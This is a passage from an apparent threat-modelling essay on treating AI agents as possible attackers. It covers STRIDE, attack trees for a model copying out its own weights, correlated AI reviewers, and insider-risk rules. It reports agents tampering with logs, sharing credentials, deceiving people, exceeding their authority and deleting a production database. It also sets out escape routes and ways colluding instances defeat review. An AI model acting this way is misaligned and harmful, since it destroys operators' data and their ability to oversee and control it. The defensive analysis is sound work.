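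Events since April give the objectors a good deal of support. UK AISI found that none of its agents tried to break out of the sandbox. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no other cases as severe. At Hugging Face the agents took code, credentials and test records, not model weights. The matrix's entries on dormant copies and decoys are as speculative as they were in April. The forecasts also missed something important, because the matrix has no entry for agents that organise themselves through a shared message board.

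However, agents used several techniques from the middle of the matrix in a real attack within three months of its publication. Incidents can also go undetected for months. One of Anthropic's four incidents occurred in January 2026, but the company found it only in August, after an earlier search had missed it. Anthropic says the model had not tried to conceal its actions. A catalogue limited to known incidents would have included this one seven months late, and the delay would probably have been longer if the agent had been trying to hide.

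Whether to wait for evidence should depend on whether the operator could undo the damage. Waiting is reasonable for the misuse of a company's own accounts, because responders can revoke the access and restore the data, but it is a poor policy for replication, where early mistakes may be impossible to correct. The forecasts would be easier to defend if each rating had a date. The author recommends retesting with every major new model, and the entry for recursive replication needed retesting within a month.

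### A matrix without malice

A threat model can rely less on forecasts if it assumes less about the attacker. AEGIS Initiative's *ATX-1* (2026), a matrix of ten tactics and 29 techniques, also treats the agent as the source of the threat, but it assumes no malice, only that the agent can do more than it is authorized to do. In the standard example, an agent deletes emails because it has a tool for deleting them, although nobody with the right to approve the deletion has approved it. The tactics are types of failure, such as exceeding one's authority or reporting unfinished work as complete, and most come from failures that researchers had documented in running agents.

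This describes how the incidents of 2026 began, with agents that were trying to complete a task and had more access than it required. It is less convincing about what followed. An agent in UK AISI's tests invented several people to vouch for its malicious code, and OpenAI's agents recognised that their attack was outside their task but carried on. Excess capability doesn't explain why the agents chose to do these things. For now, an operator would do best to assume that a model has the ordinary goal of finishing its task, as ATX-1 does, and to prepare for the more aggressive techniques in the Loss of Control matrix.

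## STRIDE applied to a coding agent

STRIDE starts from the system, whereas ATT&CK, ATLAS and the Loss of Control matrix list things an attacker might do. A team draws a diagram of the system and checks each part against six categories of threat. With an AI agent, the result depends heavily on whether the team draws the agent inside or outside a trust boundary. Drawing it outside reveals several threats that the usual diagram, with the agent inside, misses. Neither diagram accounts well for an agent that does harm using only the permissions it already has.

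### The diagram and the six threats

*The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) recommended that every Microsoft product team use STRIDE to find threats during design. Microsoft later turned it into a procedure called STRIDE per element, which begins with a data-flow diagram. The diagram has four kinds of element: processes (running code), data stores (data at rest, such as a file or database), data flows (information moving between elements) and external entities (people or systems outside the team's control). Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries. A typical diagram has 10 to 150 elements, according to Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*.

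Each threat violates a property a secure system should have. The meanings below follow Shostack's *STRIDE chart* (2007), and the last column follows Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling*.

| Threat | Property it violates | Meaning | Elements it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Impersonating someone or something | External entities, processes |
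| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | Denying that one performed an action | External entities, processes, data stores that hold logs |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Letting someone see information they have no right to see | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | Availability | Blocking or degrading a service for its users | Processes, data stores, data flows |
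| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining abilities without permission | Processes |

A data store can't suffer elevation of privilege because it has no privileges of its own. Somebody can impersonate an external entity, such as a person, and the entity can deny having done something, but Microsoft sees little sense in applying the other four threats to it. Logs are a special case because they are usually the defence against false denials, so an attacker who wants to deny something may attack the log first.

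The table lists threats to each element, so the entry for a process covers what somebody could do to the process, not what the process might do to neighbouring elements. A team that draws an AI agent as a process and follows the table will therefore produce a list of ways to attack the agent. The table reflects the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates, and Shostack expects other organisations to extend or replace it.

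### AI versions of STRIDE

Most published versions of STRIDE for AI keep this perspective. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) retains all six threats and gives each a new meaning. Spoofing becomes a fake service that imitates a trusted model to collect users' prompts. Tampering becomes the poisoning of training data, and repudiation becomes the loss of records needed to trace an output to its source. In information disclosure, an attacker recovers training data by querying the model, and in denial of service, the attacker exhausts its computing power.

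Elevation of privilege becomes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. This treats the training as a barrier that an attacker gets past, which puts the model on the defender's side. If the training had failed and the model itself had harmful aims, nobody would need a jailbreak, and there would be no threats to list in this category.

The method has four steps. The team maps how data flows from where it enters the system to the model's output, marking what Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz call "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries". It then checks each boundary against the six STRIDE threats, builds attack trees for the threats it finds, and uses a risk score to choose remedies.

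The researchers tested STRIDE-AI on one sandboxed chatbot built on Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024. The chatbot answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' emails. Of 150 attempts with 50 hostile prompts, 80% succeeded. After the researchers stripped markup from retrieved documents and clearly labelled the emails as outside text, the rate fell to 15%. These fixes are worthwhile, but the test doesn't show that STRIDE-AI finds threats other methods miss. The main finding was prompt injection, which already heads the best-known list of weaknesses in language-model applications. The test also couldn't have revealed a hostile model, because every attack came from outside.

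Mauri and Damiani published an older method, also called STRIDE-AI, in 2021 to find weaknesses in machine-learning assets such as training data. Von der Assen and colleagues criticise it for relying on manual work and a single test case.

Most versions of STRIDE made for agents don't treat the agent as a possible attacker. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. It covers prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe use of tools and subverted reasoning, and in nearly all of these an outsider manipulates the agent. The accompanying software uses vision models to read system diagrams and list the threats. After the models were trained on about 1,200 computer-generated examples, one found three weaknesses in a diagram where it had previously found one. The model had learned to apply the new category, but this is not evidence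 that the category catches more real attacks.

*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) applies STRIDE to OpenClaw, the personal assistant that MITRE also studied. At each of three trust boundaries, the analysis starts by identifying the attacker-controlled data that crosses it, so it cannot capture a harmful decision that originates with the agent.

The exception is *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), which proposes a way to give agents verifiable identities. In its version of STRIDE, elevation of privilege means an agent exceeds its delegated authority, for instance by overspending its budget or working past its time limit. Repudiation means a human owner disowns what the agent did. Spoofing and denial of service still have outside attackers, so the agent is an attacker in some categories and a tool in others.

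### The coding agent inside the boundary

In this example, a developer sends tasks to a company's coding agent and receives the finished work. The agent reads and changes code in a repository. It downloads packages (reusable pieces of software) from a store shared with other agents and people, and can publish packages there. It gets passwords and keys from a credential store and records its actions in an activity log.

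Most teams would draw the agent as a trusted process. The developer stands outside a dotted line as an external entity. Inside it are the agent and the four data stores, and eight data flows connect to the agent:

- tasks coming in from the developer, and finished work going back
- code coming in from the repository, and changes going back
- packages coming in from the package store, and new packages going back
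- credentials coming in
- log entries going out

Only the tasks and the finished work cross the trust boundary, so the team will examine those first, though it need not ignore the rest. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues imagine a theorist who sees no reason to worry about anything inside a boundary and a practitioner who replies that anything can fail. They sympathise with both and recommend spending effort in proportion to exposure, which puts the coding agent's use of credentials and its changes to shared packages near the bottom of the list.

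### The same agent outside the boundary

Suppose the team now moves the agent across the dotted line and treats it as an external entity. Hernan and colleagues made a similar change to their example, a system that collects sales figures. They redrew the salespeople's computers as external entities and called this "a powerful change", because an attacker on those computers could do anything, whatever the designers intended.

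The six flows between the agent and the data stores now cross the boundary. *Threat Modeling* requires that a process always do the reading and writing, so the diagram also needs the services that answer the agent's requests for code, packages, credentials and logging. Each service is a process, so all six threats apply to it.

| Threat | Agent inside: somebody attacks it | Agent outside: it attacks the system |
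|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | An outsider poses as the developer and assigns a task | The agent acts as the developer or as another agent |
| Tampering | An outsider alters a package that the agent installs | The agent alters a package that others install, or changes the log |
| Repudiation | The developer denies having assigned a task | Nobody can establish whether the agent or the developer made a change |
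| Information disclosure | An outsider reads credentials from the agent's memory | The agent reads credentials or code that its task doesn't require |
| Denial of service | An outsider floods the agent with tasks | The agent fills the package store or locks others out of the repository |
| Elevation of privilege | An outsider runs commands with the agent's permissions | The agent gains administrator rights over a service |

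The difference is greatest where the agent's identity is unclear. If the agent is inside the trust boundary, letting it use the developer's credentials looks like a harmless convenience. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which examines five incidents involving coding agents or developers' credentials, finds that services can't distinguish an agent's actions from its human's. It also cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source programs that connect agents to tools, 53% of which rely on fixed keys or personal tokens. Such credentials generally work for whoever holds them. If the agent is outside the boundary, the team would give it its own account and credentials that cover one task and then expire. That would deal with spoofing and much of the repudiation problem.

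The inside diagram also misses the threat of the agent changing a shared component. The team would have considered a poisoned package arriving from elsewhere, but would have had little reason to consider the agent as its source. Everyone who installs from the shared package store depends on whoever can write to it, so the team should ask whether the agent needs to publish there. METR found that OpenAI's agents used their shared package store as a message board, so even harmless-looking files deserve attention.

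A log that the agent writes itself is adequate only if the agent is assumed to be honest. If it may be hostile, the services it calls should record its requests where it has no permission to write. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

If the team treated the agent as an external entity, STRIDE would cover only spoofing and repudiation, so the team would stop asking whether somebody could tamper with the agent's instructions or steal credentials from its memory. The label also isn't quite accurate, because the operator chooses the model, sets its permissions and can stop it, which is more control than Microsoft had over its customers' computers. But the operator doesn't control what the agent decides to do with those permissions, and that matters more for threat modelling.

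The team therefore needs both diagrams. Hernan and colleagues likewise recommend drawing their sales system a second time, from the salespeople's side, with the server as an outsider. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a teaching text, offers a compromise that keeps the agent as a process but puts a trust boundary between it and each tool it calls. The team then needs only one diagram, but the boundary alone doesn't make anyone consider a hostile agent. The text gives students two threats specific to agents: a planted instruction and a message that includes the wrong patient's data. A team that uses this diagram should examine each boundary crossing in both directions.

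### Harm within granted permissions

Now suppose the developer asks the agent to repair a payment feature, and the agent deliberately leaves a weakness in the code. It uses its own account and changes only files it is allowed to change, and the log is complete. Or suppose it reviews a colleague's code, notices a serious flaw and doesn't report it.

A determined analyst could find labels for both. Hernan and colleagues define integrity as people changing data only "in appropriate ways", so the weak code might count as tampering. Shostack's definition of denial of service includes degrading a service, which could cover the careless review. But STRIDE's categories are useful mainly for identifying remedies, and here they lead to the wrong ones. Access controls and digital signatures, the usual protections against tampering, would confirm only that the agent was allowed to make the change and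 that nobody had altered it since.

STRIDE's elevation of privilege category covers someone who does what they are not permitted to do. As Beyer (2026) explains in *TRACE*, a threat-modelling method for organisations that spread power over many people and systems, it largely leaves out someone who uses their permission harmfully, such as an administrator who ships a release with a backdoor. Beyer distinguishes authorisation, a check on a single action, from authority, everything the holder of a role can cause. The coding agent may have very narrow authorisation and wide authority. It can change only one repository, but if thousands of customers run that code, a single change reaches them all.

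Permitted actions can also do harm in combination, as Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from the software security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of an agent that retrieves sensitive data with one tool and then includes it in a reply that a user can see. STRIDE classifies the result as information disclosure, but its procedure checks one element at a time, so it never prompts the team to ask what two permitted flows could do together.

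STRIDE has the same difficulty with several agents. Many companies would have a second instance of the model review the coding agent's work, and STRIDE would treat that review as a safeguard. If both instances had the same harmful aim, the review would be worthless. Beyer finds that no mainstream method models combinations of actors, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* likewise faults STRIDE for not explicitly considering how agents affect each other.

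### Persuading a person

An agent that lacks a permission can also ask for it. Suppose the coding agent tells the developer, plausibly but falsely, that it can't finish the task without access to the customer database, and the developer agrees. This isn't spoofing, because both are who they appear to be. It isn't elevation of privilege either, because the developer was entitled to grant the permission.

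Neither diagram would prompt the team to check whether what the agent tells the developer is true. If the agent is drawn inside the system, its message to the developer is a data flow, and the team checks only whether anybody could alter, read or block it. If the agent is drawn outside, it and the developer are both external entities, so their exchange falls outside the system the team is analysing.

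Shostack acknowledges that leaving people out of threat models has led to problems such as phishing, and he calls modelling people well an open problem. He attributes phishing to poor authentication of emails, websites and users. Better authentication would not help against the coding agent, which does not need to impersonate anyone.

OWASP lists threats to people, including manipulating users and overloading human reviewers, but it mostly assumes an outside attacker. One of its examples of deception better fits a model that is itself the adversary. An agent hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out, and falsely claimed to have impaired vision.

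### A seventh category or a different diagram

OWASP says that methods such as STRIDE must be expanded for AI. Its list of 17 threats includes a promising candidate for a seventh STRIDE category, "Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors", which covers agents that adopt harmful strategies "without direct malicious input". Yet its longer description of this threat begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports a similar mixture in OWASP's separate top ten, where "rogue agents" may be either compromised or misaligned. A team would need to separate the two, because blocking hostile input helps only against compromise.

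*Agentic AI Security* (Novack, 2025) proposes adding two categories to STRIDE, lack of accountability and misunderstanding, and places 7 of 25 OWASP threats in them. Lack of accountability overlaps with repudiation. Misunderstanding covers a model that judges badly because it lacks context or someone has interfered with it. It may not cover an agent that does poor work on purpose, since that agent may have understood the task perfectly.

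Each of the original six threats violates a property, and a category for deliberately poor work would need one too. The obvious choice is good faith, meaning that the agent does the task as well as it can and reports honestly on the result. However, software can't check good faith at the moment of an action, as it can an identity or a permission. The category would also apply to every task the agent performs, so it would give the team little idea where to look first, though it might still be a useful reminder of the threat.

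Persuasion is easier to add. The team could extend the element table to count deception as a threat to any external entity that is a person. It would then list, for each person on the diagram, what an agent might talk them into, such as granting a permission, approving a change or dismissing an alert. Most of these lists would be short, and many of the entries would have a practical remedy, such as requiring a second person's approval.

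Beyer leaves the six categories alone and changes what the team writes down before using them. TRACE records the threat actors, roles and assets, the places where trust or control passes from one part of the organisation to another, and the critical invariants, which are properties that must remain true. The team then applies STRIDE and attack trees to all of this. For the coding agent, the invariants might be:

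- No code reaches customers until somebody other than its author has tested it.
- No agent can change a package that other agents install.
- No agent can alter the record of its own actions.
- Requests for new permissions go to somebody who isn't waiting for the agent's work.

There is little evidence yet that TRACE works better in practice. Beyer developed it while reviewing the security of blockchain systems, and its empirical validation remains an open question. He gave it the top score on every feature in his own comparison with nine older methods. But a team can add invariants to an ordinary STRIDE analysis in an afternoon, and they address the permitted actions that the six categories miss, so adding them is more worthwhile than adding a seventh category.

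Of the four invariants, only the one about testing addresses deliberately poor work, and its value depends on who does the testing. Another instance of the same model shouldn't count as an independent tester. Even an independent tester may miss a flaw that the agent has carefully hidden, so the team should also limit how many customers receive a new change at once.

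## An attack tree for a model copying out its own weights

An attack tree starts from a single harm and works backwards through everything an attacker would need to do, whereas STRIDE checks a system one element at a time. Adding numbers to the tree lets a team estimate how likely an attack is to succeed and which defence would reduce that chance most. But the standard arithmetic assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely when they depend on many instances of one model. This assumption can make the estimated risk about fifty times too high or a hundred times too low, depending on what the instances are doing.

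### The rules

Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999) illustrates the method with a safe. The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, opening the safe, and the nodes below it are ways to do that, such as picking the lock, learning the combination or cutting the safe open. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node. An AND node requires all of its children. To overhear the combination, for instance, a thief must listen to a conversation and also get the owner to say the combination during it. The team gives a value to each leaf, which is an action at the end of a branch, and uses these to calculate the values of the nodes above, up to the root.

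| Quantity | AND node | OR node |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Sum of the children | Cheapest child |
| Lowest skill needed | Most demanding child | Least demanding child |
| Probability of success | p₁ × p₂ × … | 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)… |

Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer's *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (2012) illustrates the cost rules with an attack on a server. An insider needs both a connection to the internal network, which costs €100, and a colleague's password, which costs €200. Stealing the server instead costs €400, so the cheapest attack costs €300. The OR rule for probability, often written 1 − ∏(1 − p), gives the chance that at least one child succeeds. Kordy and her co-authors warn that the probability rules work only if no action in the tree depends on another.

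In *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005), Mauw and Oostdijk worked out when such calculations are reliable. They define a tree as a set of possible attacks, each a collection of leaves. This definition leaves out the order of the steps and how the analyst grouped them, so two trees that describe the same attacks should give the same result. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that this holds if the AND rule distributes over the OR rule, as multiplication does over addition. The rules for cost and skill meet this condition, but those for probability don't.

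An attack tree contains only the attacker's actions. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) adds defences at any level, and attacks on those defences. In its example, a data centre hires a security guard to protect its doors. The guard needs keys to every room, so an intruder could get in by bribing or overpowering the guard or stealing the keys. If an undefended action would succeed with probability a, and a defence would independently stop it with probability d, the defended action succeeds with probability a × (1 − d).

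### The tree

The root goal is to have a copy of the model running outside the operator's servers. The model must obtain a readable copy of its weights, move the copy out and run it elsewhere, so the root is an AND node. Each step is an OR node with the same three children: access the operator has already granted, permission the model gains, and help from a person. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic.

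| Step | Access already granted | Permission gained | Help from a person | Step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain a readable copy | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Move it out | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Run it elsewhere | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.3 |

The first row works out as 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.496, which rounds to 0.5. One attempt at the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.015.

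An attack tree for an outsider would be larger. In the trees that *MATRA* (2026) builds for OpenClaw, an attacker who wants to steal data must also manipulate the agent.

Unlike the other two columns, the column for access already granted records facts that the operator can look up. Each entry should therefore be 0 or 1, and a fraction means only that the operator is unsure what it has granted. If a check showed that the model could already read its weights, the first step would be certain and the result would double to 0.03.

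The leaves may also depend on each other. If they were independent, the chance that people would help the model with all three steps would be 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001. But if anyone willing to help with the hardest step, moving the copy out, would also help with the other two, the chance rises to 0.05, over three times the result for the whole tree.

The way a team does the calculation can also introduce dependence. The tree contains 27 possible attacks, one for each combination of means. If a team listed all 27 and combined them with the OR rule, it would get 0.0196, whereas the tree gives 0.0145 before rounding. The results differ because each leaf appears in nine of the attacks, and the OR rule treats every appearance as an independent chance. This can happen when the rules don't meet Mauw and Oostdijk's condition.

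### A hundred instances

Now suppose the operator runs a hundred instances and each makes one attempt. Only one has to succeed, so if the attempts are independent, the OR rule gives a probability of 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 0.78. But the instances have the same weights and face the same defences, so whatever stops one may stop them all. If they all succeed or fail together, the probability stays at 0.015.

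The average number of escaped copies is 1.5 in both cases. If the attempts are independent, the operator would most likely face a handful of copies. If they all succeed or all fail together, the operator would probably face none, but would have a 1.5% chance of facing a hundred.

Real instances probably fall in between. Suppose an attempt can succeed only if the operator's defences have a particular weakness, which is present either for every instance or for none. The table varies how common the weakness is and how easy it is to exploit.

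| Chance that the weakness exists | Chance that an attempt then succeeds | One attempt | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.78 |
| 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 0.015 | 1 | 0.015 | 0.015 |

Single attempts would succeed equally often in all four cases. A team would need to run many attempts against one set of defences, and then against others, to tell the cases apart.

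The figure of 0.78 assumes each instance must complete all three steps itself, so the probability can be higher if instances pass results to each other. One instance can obtain the copy, another can move it out and a third can arrange for it to run, so the attack needs only one success at each step. With ten instances, sharing raises the probability from 0.14 to 0.63. With a hundred, it raises it from 0.78 to more than 0.999. OpenAI's agents shared credentials and code in this way, so an operator should plan for sharing unless it can prevent its instances from communicating.

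### Two reviewers

Suppose the operator also requires two reviewers to approve any transfer out of its servers, and both reviewers are instances of an AI model. In an attack–defence tree, the review is a defence under the second step. Like the guard at the data centre, the reviewers can be attacked, and the attacker must compromise both.

If each reviewer is compromised with probability 0.01, independently of the other, the probability that both are compromised is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. But if both are instances of one model, whatever leads one to approve a harmful transfer may well lead the other to do the same. The probability could then be as high as 0.01, in which case the second reviewer would add no protection and the probability of the whole attack would rise from 1.5 to 150 in a million.

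Dependence between the hundred attempts lowered the chance that at least one would succeed, which is all the attacker needs. Dependence between the two reviewers helps the attacker, because it raises the chance that both fail together. An operator therefore can't correct for dependence by adding one safety margin to the final figure.

The 0.01 may itself be far too low, because it averages over all circumstances, including those in which the model is harmless and the review isn't needed. The threat model assumes a hostile model. Under that assumption, if the reviewers are instances of the same model, the chance that they are compromised could be close to 1. Instances don't always act alike, but nearly all of the OpenAI agents that METR examined joined the attack on Hugging Face.

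### How often do different models fail together?

Using a different model for each reviewer helps, but probably much less than the multiplication rule implies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

If two reviewers are each compromised with probability p, and the correlation between them is ρ, both are compromised with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Forecasting errors differ from approving a theft, so the table uses these correlations only to show how quickly the benefit of a second reviewer disappears as ρ rises.

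| Correlation | Both reviewers compromised | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 0.3 | 0.0031 | 31 times |
| 0.77 | 0.0077 | 77 times |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 times |

Even with the lowest figure for people, the joint failure is eleven times as likely. The problem therefore affects people too, though it appears to be worse with AI.

The operator's choice of models makes some difference. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It also found that accurate models tended to share errors, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more similar as capability increased. The two best models on the market may therefore make the same mistakes.

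Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to choose better pairs. They compressed the outputs of 38 models in pairs to measure how much structure each pair shared, then compared the models' wrong answers on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, roughly half but still above chance. The operator also needs to check what its reviewers run on, because products from two vendors may use the same underlying model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, calls this "common-mode exposure".

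The rule for combining the reviewers' verdicts also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. This favours a rule that lets any reviewer block a transfer, although such a rule would also block many harmless ones. Adding 14 models to the best one cut the share of questions that every model missed from 9.5% to 1.6%, which is a modest gain compared with what independent errors would have given. If errors had been independent, and the other 14 models had been right only half the time, that share would have been about six in a million.

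All these studies measure unintentional mistakes. Two models from different developers could make similar mistakes and still have different aims. Mixing models would then protect against deliberate theft better than the correlations between their mistakes suggest. Nobody has measured this for reviewers guarding a model's weights.

Established methods can include dependence in the calculation. Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions*, call independence "unrealistic for real-life situations". They pair the tree with a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which actions affect the probability of others. In their example, antivirus software runs with probability 0.9 if somebody has installed it and 0 if nobody has. To capture the dependence between the reviewers, the network would need a node for whether the model has a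 harmful aim, with arrows to both reviewers and to the instance attempting the theft.

A team without time for this can draw one leaf instead of two, representing a single event that compromises every reviewer that uses the same model. Either way, the team must model dependence between instances explicitly, because the leaf values alone don't show it and it can have a larger effect than any one of them.

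### What the numbers leave out

Nobody has the data to assign reliable values to these leaves. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) shows how to calculate with ranges, since the values in an attack tree are usually not known exactly. *QuADTool* (2024) is a program that propagates uncertainty up an attack–defence tree. These methods represent the uncertainty better than single numbers do, but the result may be too vague to use. If the three steps had ranges of 0.3 to 0.7, 0.03 to 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, the probability of the whole attack could be anywhere from 0.0009 to 0.126.

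*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks the risk from human attackers down into the number of attackers, how often each attacks in a year, the chance of success at each ATT&CK tactic and the financial damage. When a model runs as thousands of instances, it is harder to say what counts as one attacker or one attempt. Laboratory tests don't supply the probabilities, because they mostly measure what models can do when told to.

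Even a developer can be unsure how to rate its own models' risk in broad terms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating after recent incidents but added that its arguments probably still supported "very low". A team should therefore not put much weight on the difference between estimates of 0.015 and 0.02.

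A tree may also be missing a branch. Schneier accepts that analysts will forget attacks, and advises them to have other people add to the tree, over several months if necessary. Omitting an alternative route makes the estimated probability too low, while omitting a necessary step makes it too high. If the model had one more route to the goal with a probability of 0.05, the total would rise from 0.015 to 0.064, so one missing route could matter more than all the listed routes combined.

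Commenters in *but have the weights left the server*, an online discussion after the Hugging Face attack, raise both kinds of omission. Several argue that developers keep the weights on different machines from those where agents run code, so a model that has broken out of its sandbox is still far from reaching them. Another points out that a rogue system might not need the weights if it could keep running on the operator's own servers with stolen credentials. That would be a rogue deployment without copying out the weights, and it needs its own tree because the goal is different. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview also assesses self-exfiltration and persistent rogue internal deployment as separate pathways.

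An attacker that adapts is hard to represent with fixed probabilities. *How hard can it be?* (2024), which applies attack trees to campaigns recorded by MITRE, assumes an attacker who knows the whole tree and takes the route most likely to succeed. An OR node then takes the highest probability among its children, and the copying attack has a probability of 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.003. The paper presents this attacker as a worst case, but the result is only a fifth of the 0.015 given by the ordinary OR rule, because the attacker commits to one route. A model that tries another route after each failure is closer to the ordinary rule. Neither rule covers a model that learns from its failures, which would make later attempts more likely to succeed.

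Costs are even less useful. Schneier tells analysts to consider an attacker's money, skill, access and willingness to take risks, and notes that organised criminals may accept prison. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* suggests that time may be a better measure than money for a skilled attacker who does the work personally. But the operator pays for a model's computing time, and some of OpenAI's agents willingly gave up their own runs. It would be more useful to count the permissions the model still lacks. An AND node would add up its children's counts, including any shared permission only once, and an OR node would take the smallest. A zero at the root would mean that the model could complete the whole attack with the access it already had, and the team could find this out without estimating any probabilities.

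### Ranking defences

Defenders of attack trees reply that the numbers needn't be right, because a team can use them to compare defences. Schneier does this with the safe. The cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knows the combination. If the owner raises that person's pay enough that the bribe would have to be $80,000, the cheapest attack becomes threatening the person, which costs $60,000. Part of the raise would therefore be wasted, and that is true even if the prices are somewhat wrong.

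The same approach works for the copying tree. Suppose the operator can afford one of three defences:

- Remove the model's existing access to readable weights, which lowers that leaf from 0.30 to 0.
- Make it harder for staff to help move the copy out, which cuts that leaf by four-fifths.
- Persuade cloud companies to check their customers, which halves the chance that a person helps to run the copy elsewhere, from 0.20 to 0.10.

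The least certain number in the tree is probably the 0.05 chance that a person helps to move the copy out. The table shows the probability of the whole attack, before any defence is applied, if that chance is 0.01, 0.05 or 0.20.

| Defence | If 0.01 | If 0.05 | If 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0088 | 0.0145 | 0.0357 |
| Remove existing access | 0.0050 | 0.0082 | 0.0202 |
| Restrict help from staff | 0.0077 | 0.0088 | 0.0130 |
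| Check cloud customers | 0.0062 | 0.0103 | 0.0254 |

In every column, removing access is better than checking cloud customers. Neither defence affects the step that contains the uncertain number, so an error in that number can't change their order. Restricting help from staff goes from the worst of the three to the best across the columns. It overtakes removing access when the number is about 0.06, which is too close to the original guess to tell from the tree which of the two is better. The operator should find out more about its staff procedures before choosing between these two defences.

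A team can test dependence in the same way. Suppose the operator has one AI reviewer and is considering a second instance of the same model. Adding the second removes 99% of the remaining risk if the two fail independently, far more than any of the three defences in the table. If they always fail together, it removes none and ranks last. Changing any leaf in the table has a smaller effect than this, so the first number to vary is how often the second reviewer fails when the first one has.

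## Insider-risk rules applied to AI models

Organisations that hold secrets have long planned for attackers who already have access, because employees sometimes steal, leak or sabotage. In June 2026 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, asked the American government to extend its insider-threat rules to AI models. The official definition of an insider threat fits a deployed model well, apart from the word "person", but many of the defences built on it fit badly because a model needs different tactics from an employee.

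### Authorised access, used "wittingly or unwittingly"

The American rules began with an executive order of October 2011, which required agencies with classified networks to set up programmes against insider threats. A national policy followed in November 2012, and both appear in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents*. The policy defines an insider as "any person with authorized access" to a government resource, such as information, a network or personnel. The threat is that this person "will use her/his authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm" to national security. The Department of Commerce defines "insider risk" in almost the same words.

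The American definition counts everyone with access as an insider, including the loyal majority. Martin and Mercer (2025) report in *I'm Sorry Dave* that Britain's authority on personnel security counted only people who exploited their access, or intended to, until it broadened its definition in 2023. An analyst using the older British definition would have to decide what a model intended before calling it an insider. Under the American definition, a model becomes an insider when its operator gives it access, if we set aside the definition's use of the word "person".

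The words "or unwittingly" mean the definition of the threat also covers unintentional harm. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident in May at PocketOS, which supplies software to automotive businesses. An AI agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted the company's production database and its backups. The agent did harm with authorised access, whether or not it understood what it was doing. By contrast, Shah and colleagues' test for misalignment depends on whether the AI acted "knowingly".

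Intent still matters when an organisation decides how to respond. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* separates negligent and accidental insiders from intentional ones, who act for personal benefit or out of a grievance. OpenAI's agents had neither motive when they took over their operator's computers, and they were hardly careless. A programme applying CISA's types to AI would need to add a motive, such as finishing a task, even by forbidden means.

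The Pentagon defines an insider threat more narrowly, as involving an act "in contravention of law or policy" (*The DoD Insider Threat Program*, 2024). The PocketOS agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands, according to the company's chief executive, so it may not have broken any policy. The Pentagon also defines authorised access as holding an active identity card, pass or credential. An agent with its own credential arguably has authorised access, but one that uses an employee's may not, even though it can reach the same files.

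### The Apollo memorandum

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces the official definitions of an insider to two elements: authorised access to something valuable, and actions that can damage national security, intentionally or not. The memorandum examines whether AI models meet both.

It documents a good deal of access:

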